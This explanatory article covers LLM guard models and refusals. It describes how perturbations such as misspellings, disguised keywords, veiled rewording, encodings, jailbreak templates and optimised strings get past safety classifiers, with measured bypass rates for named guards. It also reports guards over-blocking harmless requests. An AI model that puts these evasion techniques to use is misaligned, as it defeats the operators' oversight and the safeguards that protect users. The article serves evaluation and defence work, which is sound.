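# How robust safety classifiers are to altered inputs, and how they combine with a model's own refusals

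## What guard models and model refusals do

Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models usually protect them against misuse in two ways. They train the language model that answers the user, called the base model, to turn down harmful requests, and they add a separate model, called a guard, to check the text going in, the text coming out, or both. Researchers also call a guard a "guardrail" or "safety classifier". A refusal is the base model's own trained decision not to help. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper introducing a guard of that name, distinguishes the two methods by their effect on the base model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Refusal training changes these weights, while a guard works from outside the model and leaves them unchanged.

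### One request, start to finish

An input guard receives the user's message before the main model does. For this check, Llama Guard 4, an open guard from Meta, receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last user message. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories violated. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers should leave the base model's answer out of this check. An "unsafe" label doesn't have to end the conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open input guard, also lists routing the request elsewhere, logging it, and escalating it for review as possible responses.

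If the input guard passes the message, the base model reads it along with the rest of the conversation. The base model then writes text rather than returning a label, and that text may be a full answer, a refusal or something in between.

The output guard then reads that text. Meta's instructions require giving it the user's message too, because the question supplies context for judging the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic system whose output guard read only the response, so it could miss a harmful answer whose wording made sense only next to the request. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", checks the request first and then rechecks the whole exchange every few tokens (word fragments) as the base model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

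The response a user receives depends on whether the model or a guard stopped the request. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model is ordinary text, while a block by a guard ends the response with a machine-readable stop signal. When the guard blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2 in the Claude apps, the user normally sees a notice and then an answer from a less capable model, though a few kinds of request get no answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

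Classifier blocks and model refusals are easy to confuse in a log. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that "classifier blocks are distinct from model refusals", but their guide gives both the same stop signal. This does not match Anthropic's developer page, so anyone counting blocks first has to find out which convention the data follow.

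### Scores and thresholds

Most guards compute a score before producing a decision. Llama Guard is a language model that generates its verdict as a word, after assigning that word a probability. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score and then applying a threshold to it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for a text *x* with score *S(x)* and threshold *τ*. The guard passes the text if *S(x)* ≤ *τ* and otherwise returns nothing.

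The miss rate is the probability that *S(x)* ≤ *τ* when *x* is harmful, and the false positive rate is the probability that *S(x)* > *τ* when *x* is harmless. Raising *τ* can only increase the miss rate and reduce the false positive rate.

In practice, some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold can block every harmful text and pass every harmless one. Suppose a guard gives 0.55 to a carefully worded request for a poison and 0.60 to a nurse's question about lethal doses. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, a threshold of 0.7 passes both, and a threshold of 0.58 passes the request for a poison but blocks the nurse's question.

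Developers therefore often choose a false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the misses that result. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a guard would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system, run on a month of real traffic without acting on its decisions, would have blocked 0.05% of queries. That system was aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject few users raise.

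Kumar and colleagues propose that any attempt to reduce misses must reduce usefulness or raise false positives. This holds for a fixed guard with a movable threshold, but it seems too strong as a law about guards in general, because retraining changes the scores themselves. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, paid testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the final system than in the older design, and the final system also blocked less ordinary traffic (0.05% against 0.073%).

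In the summer of 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a guard that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless. It later rewrote the guard's written rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the guard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. Anthropic also says the new guard still generally fires on harmful requests, but gives no miss rate.

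### How developers train refusal, and why it has no dial

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model pairs of prompts and good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. When some of the pairs match a harmful prompt with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

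A second stage, reinforcement learning, has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones. At OpenAI, this stage long rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme that replaced it in GPT-5. Each answer gets a safety grade *s* and a helpfulness grade *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward, so the model learns to help partially where it can, by offering general information or an alternative.

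Neither stage sets a numerical threshold above which the model refuses. The trained model generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token, and a refusal is one possible output. To make a model refuse more or less often, developers typically change the share of refusals in the training data and train again, as *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) explains. Standing instructions can also shift the model's behaviour, but they don't give calibrated control over how often it refuses.

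Jain and colleagues built an exception, a model whose own refusals have an adjustable threshold like a guard model's. They put a special marker at the start of every training response, one for refusals and another for answers. After training, the developer can use the probability of the refusal marker as a score and set a threshold on it without retraining.

A model's refusals also produce false positives, and developers have no setting they can simply relax to fix this. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace these false positives to cues that a model learns from harmful training prompts. Some of the cues are harmless phrases that happened to appear in those prompts, and the model then refuses innocent requests that contain them. Editing the weights directly is not yet a dependable alternative. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*,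 compared three training methods on three open models and found that none could spread refusal across many components, preserve general ability and keep behaviour correctable by small edits all at once.

### Types of guard

The smallest guards that read text directly are classifiers that cannot generate text. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023) introduces one called Adversarial Prompt Shield, which is built on DistilBERT, a compact text-reading model, and has 66 million parameters in total. Two added layers convert DistilBERT's representation of the conversation into a score between 0 and 1. Such guards are fast and cheap to run, but Kumar and colleagues consider them limited in handling complicated context and disguised text.

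For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta used a much larger model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and fine-tuned it on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard's instructions list the forbidden categories, so an operator can change them without retraining. However, every check adds delay because it requires running billions of parameters. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, counted downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face up to February 2025 and found that Meta's Llama Guard series made up 87% of all guard downloads, so a weakness in the series probably affects a great many products.

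Instead of training a classifier, a developer can give a general-purpose model an instruction followed by the text to classify. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their set-up, the model returns a decision without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Only the instruction can be changed, and eight alternative versions brought no significant improvement.

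An activation probe needs the least computation of all the options. It is a small function, sometimes just a weighted sum, whose input is the base model's activations rather than text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. The base model produces them anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against roughly 8 billion for a separate guard model with four billion parameters. A probe is only partly separate from the base model. It has its own weights and threshold, but it depends on the internals of one particular base model, so only someone with access to those internals can use it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often did badly on long ones.

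Large developers now chain these types together. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model to decide. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide error bars. Anthropic's version runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned guard model.

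### When both layers fail

For a single harmful request, the guard either blocks the exchange or lets it through, and the base model either refuses or complies. If several guards are chained together, a stop by any one of them counts as a block.

| | Base model refuses | Base model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | No harm: either layer would have sufficed | No harm: the guard stops what the base model would have answered |
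| Guard passes | No harm: the refusal stops it | Harmful answer reaches the user |

A harmful request that gets past the guard does damage only if the base model then complies. The guard's miss rate, measured alone, is therefore an upper limit on how often harmful requests succeed against the whole system, and the true rate may be far lower. How much lower depends on whether the guard and the base model tend to fail on the same requests.

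Live traffic is not enough to fill in this grid, because the base model never sees a request that an input guard blocks. Researchers have to run the guard and the model separately on the same inputs. Having both layers is a disadvantage when a request is harmless, since three of the four cells leave the user without a proper answer.

Kim and colleagues already counted this way in 2023, scoring an attack on a guarded model as a success only when it got past both the classifier and the language model. Falcon, an open model with little safety training, answered 61.5% of their plain harmful prompts without a guard and 9.6% with the best version of their guard. Vicuna, another open model, answered only 3.1% without a guard, so a guard could add little. They detected refusals crudely, by searching for 29 stock phrases, which counted a confused "I do not understand the question" as a refusal.

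### Classes of perturbation

A perturbation changes the form or surroundings of a text while keeping its meaning or harmful purpose. The mildest perturbations change spelling. They include common typing errors, which Bassani and Sanchez imitated by using neighbouring keys on a keyboard, and deliberate disguises of key words. Encoding goes further and writes the message in another system of symbols. It threatens a guard mainly when the base model can decode text that the guard can't.

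Rewording leaves the spelling intact and replaces blunt language with euphemism or indirection. It is hard to automate. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their reworded prompts by hand because existing tools often changed the meaning, and a prompt that is no longer harmful can't show whether a classifier detects harmful requests. Added context keeps the request and surrounds it with other material, such as a fictional scenario, computer code or a very long document. This can also happen innocently, when someone pastes in a large file.

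The most extreme alterations are optimised against the defence. A program searches for a change that makes the target fail, and the result may look like gibberish to a person. The layer that the search targets matters, because an input tuned to fool a guard succeeds only if the base model behind it also gives a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues tested whether guards would catch strings optimised against base models, whereas Bassani and Sanchez ran the same kind of search against the guards themselves.

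## How a guard bypass is measured

To measure how often a perturbation gets past a guard, researchers start with a set of harmful requests, plus a set of harmless ones to test whether the guard can still tell the two apart. They perturb every request and check that the harmful ones are still harmful. Then they run the guard on the original and altered versions with the same settings and count the labels that changed in either direction.

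In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues did this with added context. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public collections and attached five Wikipedia passages found by a search tool to each one, much as a chatbot does when it looks something up before answering. The query stayed the same, so there was little risk of losing its meaning.

A test that rewords text also needs to check that the meaning has stayed the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model rephrase chatbot responses and then discard any version whose meaning it judged to have changed. The model had over 90% precision on closely matching pairs in a standard test of sentence similarity, but it may repeat its own mistakes when it checks its own paraphrases. Whether two sentences mean the same thing can also be hard to judge. In one example, a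 guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos treat the two sentences as equivalent, although the second also implies that the user asked for something unsafe.

### Miss rates, flips and spread

Take *n* harmful requests, and write *x* for a request and *x′* for its perturbed version. As before, the guard passes a text when its score *S* is at or below the threshold *τ*. The miss rate before perturbation (*m*), the miss rate after it (*m′*) and the flip rate (*F*) are:

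*m* = (number of requests with *S(x)* ≤ *τ*) / *n*

*m′* = (number of requests with *S(x′)* ≤ *τ*) / *n*

*F* = (number of requests whose label differs between *x* and *x′*) / *n*

If *a* is the share of requests whose labels flip from blocked to passed, and *b* is the share whose labels flip from passed to blocked, then the flip rate is *F* = *a* + *b* and the change in the miss rate is *m′* − *m* = *a* − *b*. Many labels can therefore change while the miss rate barely moves. Suppose a guard misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests before a perturbation and 150 after it. It may have newly missed 50 and newly caught none, a flip rate of 5%. Or it may have newly missed 130 and newly caught 80, a flip rate of 21%, in which case its labels depend heavily on the form of the text. Across the five guards that She and colleagues tested as input guards, the flip rate averaged 10.9% and the miss rate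 rose by 7.3 points.

The flip rate is practical because it can be measured without correct labels. She et al. used it on 54,179 chatbot responses whose true safety nobody had judged. They then labelled 150 of the flips by hand and found that in 64% of them, the guard had been right before the context was added and wrong afterwards.

Published flip rates are not always comparable. Pinneri and Louizos count an original as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label, so their figure can rise but not fall as a tester adds paraphrases. She et al. compare one altered version with one original.

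For an attacker who can keep trying, a better measure is worst-case recall. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard catches, or 1 − *m*. The worst-case version takes a set of variants *V(x)* for each request and counts the request as caught only if the guard blocks all of them:

*R* = (number of requests with *S(v)* > *τ* for every *v* in *V(x)*) / *n*

The spread of scores across paraphrases doesn't depend on a threshold. If the *k* paraphrases of one text get scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ with mean *s̄*, their standard deviation is √(Σ(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)² / *k*), which the tester averages over all texts. A guard whose scores for paraphrases of one request range from 0.55 to 0.95 shows no flips at a threshold of 0.5, but flips will appear if an operator raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false positives.

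### One pass in twenty tries

Suppose a guard has a 95% chance of blocking each variant of a harmful request, independently of the others. If someone tries 20 variants, the chance that the guard blocks them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one gets through about 64% of the time.

Real variants of a request are not independent, because they share a topic and a purpose and the same guard classifies them all. Some requests contain words that the guard blocks in almost any setting. Others concern a subject that the guard's training data hardly covered, so most of their variants pass. The table keeps the average pass rate at 5% and changes only how much the rate varies between requests.

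| Pass rate of each variant | Requests with at least one pass in 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 64% |
| 10% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 44% |
| 50% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for a twentieth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% |

So the same single-try result can lead to very different outcomes for a persistent attacker. Uneven pass rates of this kind always bring the figure below 64%, but it can be higher in other cases. Variants chosen to differ from one another may succeed on different requests, and an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt can improve the odds of the next.

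Some evidence suggests that repeating one kind of perturbation brings diminishing returns. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised strings against a small open model and then tried them on a larger one. Success rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, reaching only 15% after ten. Ten independent tries with about a 1.6% chance each would also reach 15%, but the curve would climb in almost a straight line. That experiment tested base models without guards, but She and colleagues saw something similar in guards. One added passage caused most of the flips, and using up to ten caused few more. Testers therefore do better to report worst-case recall over the variants they ran than to calculate it from a single-try rate.

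### Guard tests and whole-system tests

Everything above concerns the guard alone. The attack success rate covers the whole system and counts an attempt as a success only if a harmful answer reaches the user, so it cannot exceed the guard's miss rate on the same inputs. A perturbation can widen the gap between the two rates, because when an encoding hides a request from the guard, the base model may be unable to read it too.

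Guard tests take less work, because nobody has to generate or judge answers, and they show a developer exactly which component failed. Whole-system tests come closer to what a user could obtain, but they may not show which layer stopped an attempt. Testers also need to be careful about what they count as part of the system. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open models without any guard. This fairly represents what an attacker faces, since anyone can run an open model without a guard, but a gap between the two groups' scores doesn't necessarily come from their refusal training.

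### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses inputs fixed in advance, so others can repeat it later or on another guard and compare the results directly. That is hard to do with a human tester, who may have learned new techniques since the last test. But a static test doesn't measure what happens when attackers adjust their inputs to the guard's responses, as real attackers do. In an adaptive test, the tester sees the guard's labels, or in some cases its scores or weights, and uses them to change the next input.

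Ehghaghi and colleagues report that adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues in 2025 got past 12 defences with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had reported failure rates near zero. A low miss rate on a static test is therefore weak evidence that a guard will stop a determined attacker. It is better evidence of how the guard handles accidental changes, such as typing errors and pasted documents, because these don't adapt to the guard.

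Adaptive tests are also limited, because their results depend on the tester's skill and time. If a skilled team finds no bypass in a week, a more skilled team, or the same team with another week, might still find one.

Attack success rates also depend on whether the attacker sends a single message or holds a conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares the two on 15 models in its report *Proprietary Problems*. For eight of them, the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, with some models weaker in conversation and others against single messages.

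### Counting effort

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure, where one complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the tester allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

The simplest measure of effort is the number of queries needed to get the first success. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average is 1/*p*, or 20 queries at 5%. Expert hours suit tests done by people, because people spend most of their time thinking of what to try next. Cost per success is total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. At $2 a try and a 5% success rate, it is $40. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each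 of four leading models reliably, and its highest estimate is more than a hundred times its lowest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance of a break within one attempt, which is easy to compare across models but is of little use for judging the risk from persistent attackers.

When testers never bypass the guard, the effort they spent is only a lower limit on the effort required. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on many requests, so the first success may cost thousands of dollars and the hundredth almost nothing.

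*Risk Under Pressure* measures effort in computation instead. The idea comes from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the effort needed to break it. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NL* arithmetic operations to process *L* tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations used by the target model, any helper model that rewrites the prompt, and the model that judges the answers. They then plot the share of harmful tasks on which an attack has succeeded as a function of the average computation used so far.

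Two numbers summarise the curve. "Compute to 50% risk" is the smallest average computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the tasks, and it is infinite if the curve never reaches 50%. "Average efficiency" is the increase in risk per unit of computation, averaged over the curve, and it can distinguish two attacks even when neither reaches 50%.

The team tried three kinds of attack on ten models, with at most ten tries per task. On a model with no safety training, all three succeeded every time, but optimised strings needed 6.4 times as much computation as ready-made templates to reach a 50% success rate. In another comparison, a model with extra safety training resisted repeated rewording less well than the original at low budgets and better at high ones, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either model.

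However, an attack that needs more computation doesn't always mean the model is more resistant. In one family of models, the computation that optimised strings needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. But the largest had about 15 times as many parameters, and the formula counts the computation for each step in proportion to them, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model. An attacker using a commercial service also doesn't supply that computation directly and pays only what the provider charges. The experiments included no guards and no attacks tailored to a particular defence, so they demonstrate a method of measurement more than they establish how much work a guard adds.

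None of these measures reflects how much the attacker gains, so a vague answer and a detailed one can both count as a success. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

### The Resilience Gap

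MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, turned the before-and-after comparison into a standard test in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define its headline measure as follows:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on the original prompts − safe rate on the altered prompts

The safe rate is the share of responses that an automatic grader considers acceptable. The test applies each of its attack tactics to all 1,200 starting prompts and uses the same grader for responses to the original and altered prompts. Across 39 open models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% on the original prompts to 60.07% on the altered ones, a drop of 19.81 points before rounding. On a five-step grading scale, 35 of the models dropped by at least one step. For a guard tested alone on harmful requests, the same calculation gives *m′* − *m*.

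A small gap can mean that a model was unsafe to begin with. A model that answers every harmful prompt has a gap of zero because its safe rate cannot fall any further, so the benchmark also reports the two safe rates. The average counts every tactic equally, although Goel and colleagues found that two tactics lowered the safe rate a lot and one barely changed it. Adding weak tactics to the test therefore makes every model look more resilient, even though a real attacker would use only the ones that work.

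MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the gap as a direct input to a company's risk assessment. Goel and colleagues more carefully state that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark is useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become more or less sensitive to known tactics. Worst-case recall over those tactics would be more informative about the risk from someone who will try all of them.

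### What distorts the results

A guard's training data may include the test items or close variants of them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects training data contamination. That's plausible, but many of the new prompts disguised requests differently, such as by placing them in a research or business setting, so they may have been harder. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts of the same kinds as the public ones.

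One remedy is to keep test items private, as Gray Swan does for this reason, but this makes results harder for outsiders to check. MLCommons (2026) lists attack code that others can audit and rerun among its priorities for the benchmark.

Altering a harmful request can destroy its meaning, which biases the two main kinds of test in opposite directions. Suppose a guard misses 5% of the variants that are still harmful, but 10% of all variants have become harmless gibberish, which the guard correctly passes. A test of the guard alone counts those passes as misses and records a miss rate of 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate. In a whole-system test, the same gibberish produces a harmless answer, which counts as a successful defence and lowers the attack success rate.

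Whole-system tests also depend on a grader, usually another language model. Goel and colleagues checked theirs against human-labelled examples built from 921 items and altered with every tactic. It passed 17.1% of violating responses as safe and marked 29.7% of safe responses as violating. If those rates held everywhere, it would mark 29.7% of responses as violating even if all of them were safe, but it marked only 20.1% of responses to the original prompts. Either the labelled examples were unusually difficult, or the grader makes fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts than on altered ones, in which case part of the Resilience Gap comes from the grader. Correcting for the published error rates would lower the share of responses to altered prompts counted as violating from 39.9% to about 19%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grader isn't accurate enough for a final version of the benchmark,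 but consider its signal stable enough to grade models.

The choice of threshold can also make a guard look better than it is. A developer who tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best one has partly fitted the guard to that set, and the guard will usually do worse on new data. It is safer to set the threshold beforehand on separate data, for instance at a chosen false positive rate, and keep it unchanged for the perturbed items. Using 0.5 for every guard avoids the tuning problem but creates another, because a score of 0.5 can mean quite different things in two guards.

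Small samples are a common weakness. Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the 145 new prompts, and several categories held only ten prompts each. If a guard catches five out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Some flip rates in Pinneri and Louizos may also be based on only a few responses, because the rates for responses that a guard had confidently labelled unsafe include exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. Even a guard that misses none of 100 requests could still have a true miss rate of 3%, which would mean a 46% chance of at least one pass in 20 independent tries.

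Because the same requests appear before and after perturbation, a paired test can detect smaller differences with the same sample. Young uses McNemar's test to compare guards, and it works equally well for comparing two versions of an input. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The earlier example with 130 new misses and 80 new catches gives 11.9. If a sample contains 20 variants of each of 50 requests, the 1,000 results are not independent, so margins of error should come from resampling whole requests with all their variants.

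Base models add more randomness, because many give different answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the usual one or three samples per prompt are too few to estimate how likely a model is to fail under repeated use, and recommends sampling each prompt many times.

A test with no harmless items rewards a guard for blocking everything. A test that counts only flips rewards a guard for calling everything safe, since its verdict never changes. In a mild case of this reported by Pinneri and Louizos, one of their training methods often produced the fewest flips, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate test fell.

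The choice of harmless items matters too. Young's were mostly ordinary conversations, which should be easy for a guard to classify. Artificial Analysis uses harmless requests about the same types of harm as the harmful ones, which a guard is more likely to misclassify. Testers should perturb the harmless items as well, or a guard that blocks anything with a spelling mistake will appear excellent at catching misspelled attacks.

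## Benchmark tests of guard models under small input changes

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 guards and two set-ups of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model they prompted to act as a guard. They gave each one 100 plainly harmful English prompts, both unaltered and in 15 altered versions. They also made 14 of the 15 changes to 100 harmless prompts, to check whether a guard was simply blocking anything that looked odd.

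### Spelling, rewording and encoding

Five of the changes put one typing error into each keyword, six disguised the keywords more heavily, and three encoded the whole prompt. For the remaining change, Bassani and Sanchez rewrote each harmful prompt by hand in veiled language. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the guards missed, with averages calculated from the published results. "Typical" is the mean percentage missed across the versions in a class. "Worst" is the percentage of prompts for which the guard missed at least one version.

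| Change | All 15, typical | All 15, worst | Llama Guard 3 8B, worst | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, worst | ShieldGemma 9B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Typing errors | 17 | 31 | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| Disguised keywords | 18 | 42 | 32 | 4 | 64 |
| Veiled wording | 30 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 49 |
| Encoding | 70 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each prompt had only one version with veiled wording, so the 30% for veiled wording should be compared with the 17% and 18% for a single spelling change. On that comparison, rewording defeats guards considerably more often than misspelling does. Bassani and Sanchez point out that cleaning up the input before the guard reads it could repair many typing errors, but this would not help with euphemisms because they contain no errors to correct.

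The four guards in IBM's Granite Guardian family held up best. Even in the worst case, none missed more than 5% of harmful prompts with typing errors or 7% of those with disguised keywords. However, they also blocked between 7% and 62% of harmless prompts with typing errors, depending on the guard and the kind of error, while no other guard blocked more than 3%. One way of disguising keywords made the Granite guards block 92% to 99% of harmless prompts.

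So part of these guard models' robustness comes from treating unusual spelling as a sign of danger. With a mixture of typing errors, Granite Guardian 3 8B missed one harmful prompt and blocked 11 harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 8B missed eight and blocked none. In ordinary traffic, misspelled harmless messages far outnumber misspelled attacks, so Granite Guardian would make many more mistakes than Llama Guard, though most would do less harm than a missed attack. Granite Guardian's good results on veiled wording are harder to interpret, because Bassani and Sanchez made no veiled versions of the harmless prompts.

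Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that imperceptible changes to harmless images can also make guards that read both images and text block legitimate requests.

Guards mostly failed to interpret encoded text. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B blocked every prompt in one encoding, harmful or harmless, and passed every prompt in another. Its miss rate of zero on the first encoding is therefore not evidence that it can detect harm. The study also doesn't show how many of the encoded requests a base model would have understood and answered.

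Bassani and Sanchez also tested added context by placing the harmful prompts inside 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting texts on average, but each of the 100 prompts got past it in at least one template. Another guard model, MD-Judge, missed none, but it also blocked 89% of harmless requests placed in the same templates. Whether those blocks are errors is debatable, since some operators would want to block a known jailbreak template whatever it contained.

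With only 100 prompts, a measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. The harmful prompts were also blunt, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that guards that did well might do worse on subtler ones. They tested no commercial guards and no languages other than English.

Typing errors are a problem for activation probes too. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious messages and set its threshold to give 1% false positives. About three typing errors per message, such as a neighbouring key or a wrong punctuation mark, reduced the share of malicious messages it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, although the messages still made the same request.

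### Public prompts and new prompts

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest fall in accuracy in Young's comparison of public and new prompts, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Contaminated training data and harder prompts could both have contributed. But the new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts (10 of 145, compared with about 500 of 1,300 in the public set), which can lower a guard's accuracy regardless of its training data. For example, a guard that labelled every prompt safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

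Counting only harmful prompts removes this effect. Young doesn't publish separate figures for harmful prompts, but so few of the new prompts were harmless that the overall totals limit those figures to a narrow range.

| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
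| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% → 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% → 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of the new harmful prompts as of the public ones, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy still falls after correcting for the mix, because it caught about nine in ten of the public harmful prompts but only about a third of the new ones.

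The results fit Young's suspicion of contamination. The guards that did best on the public prompts fell furthest on the new ones, as they would if they had been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. But the new prompts were also different in kind. Across all prompts of each type, the ten guards labelled requests in a business setting safe 87.3% of the time, requests presented as research 73.8%, and jailbreaks collected online 45.9%. Some of the labels are also debatable. One published example of a new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that calls this safe is not obviously wrong. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but that doesn't show that each guard's policy forbids the same things.

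Bassani and Sanchez came closer to isolating memorisation, using one family of role-play templates. The Granite guards' worst-case miss rates were at most 2% for prompts placed in the original templates, but rose to between 29% and 98% when the researchers rewrote the templates and kept their logic. The increase suggests memorisation, but the rewritten templates were probably also harder in themselves, since the rate for Llama Guard 3 8B rose from 15% to 68% even though its developers had reported no training on such attacks.

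Accuracy can also fall sharply on unfamiliar data when no test item has leaked into training. David and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on a mixture of 29 public datasets. The probes were over 99% accurate on held-out messages from the same datasets, but only 77% to 81% accurate on datasets left out of training. If guards behave similarly, unfamiliar style alone could explain a substantial part of Qwen3Guard's fall in accuracy. Young accepts that the data cannot prove contamination, and the data also don't support any particular estimate of how much of the fall contamination caused.

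Young's results also depend on how one counts answers that contain no usable verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and labelled 12.5% safe, which leaves more than a third without a clear label. With this guard, an application that blocks requests when it can't read the verdict would miss 12.5% of harmful prompts, while one that allows them would miss about half. In some of these cases the guard answered the prompt as a chatbot would. This happened in 11.1% of its responses and in 13.6% of those from Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B. Young warns that this turns a guard into a source of harmful text, though users would see that text only if the application displayed the guard's output.

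A guard's instructions can also affect its accuracy. Young tested five of the guards with seven instruction templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by no more than one percentage point.

### Harmless documents in the context

Many products add documents to the user's message, so a guard's input can be heavily altered even when nobody is trying to fool it. In She and colleagues' test with Wikipedia passages, the five models used as input guards had an average flip rate of 10.9%, ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the label changes were from correct to wrong.

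Llama Guard 4 was the least stable model. It changed its label on 24% of the queries, and about 90% of those changes were new misses, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. The two most stable models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, general-purpose models that She and colleagues prompted to act as guards.

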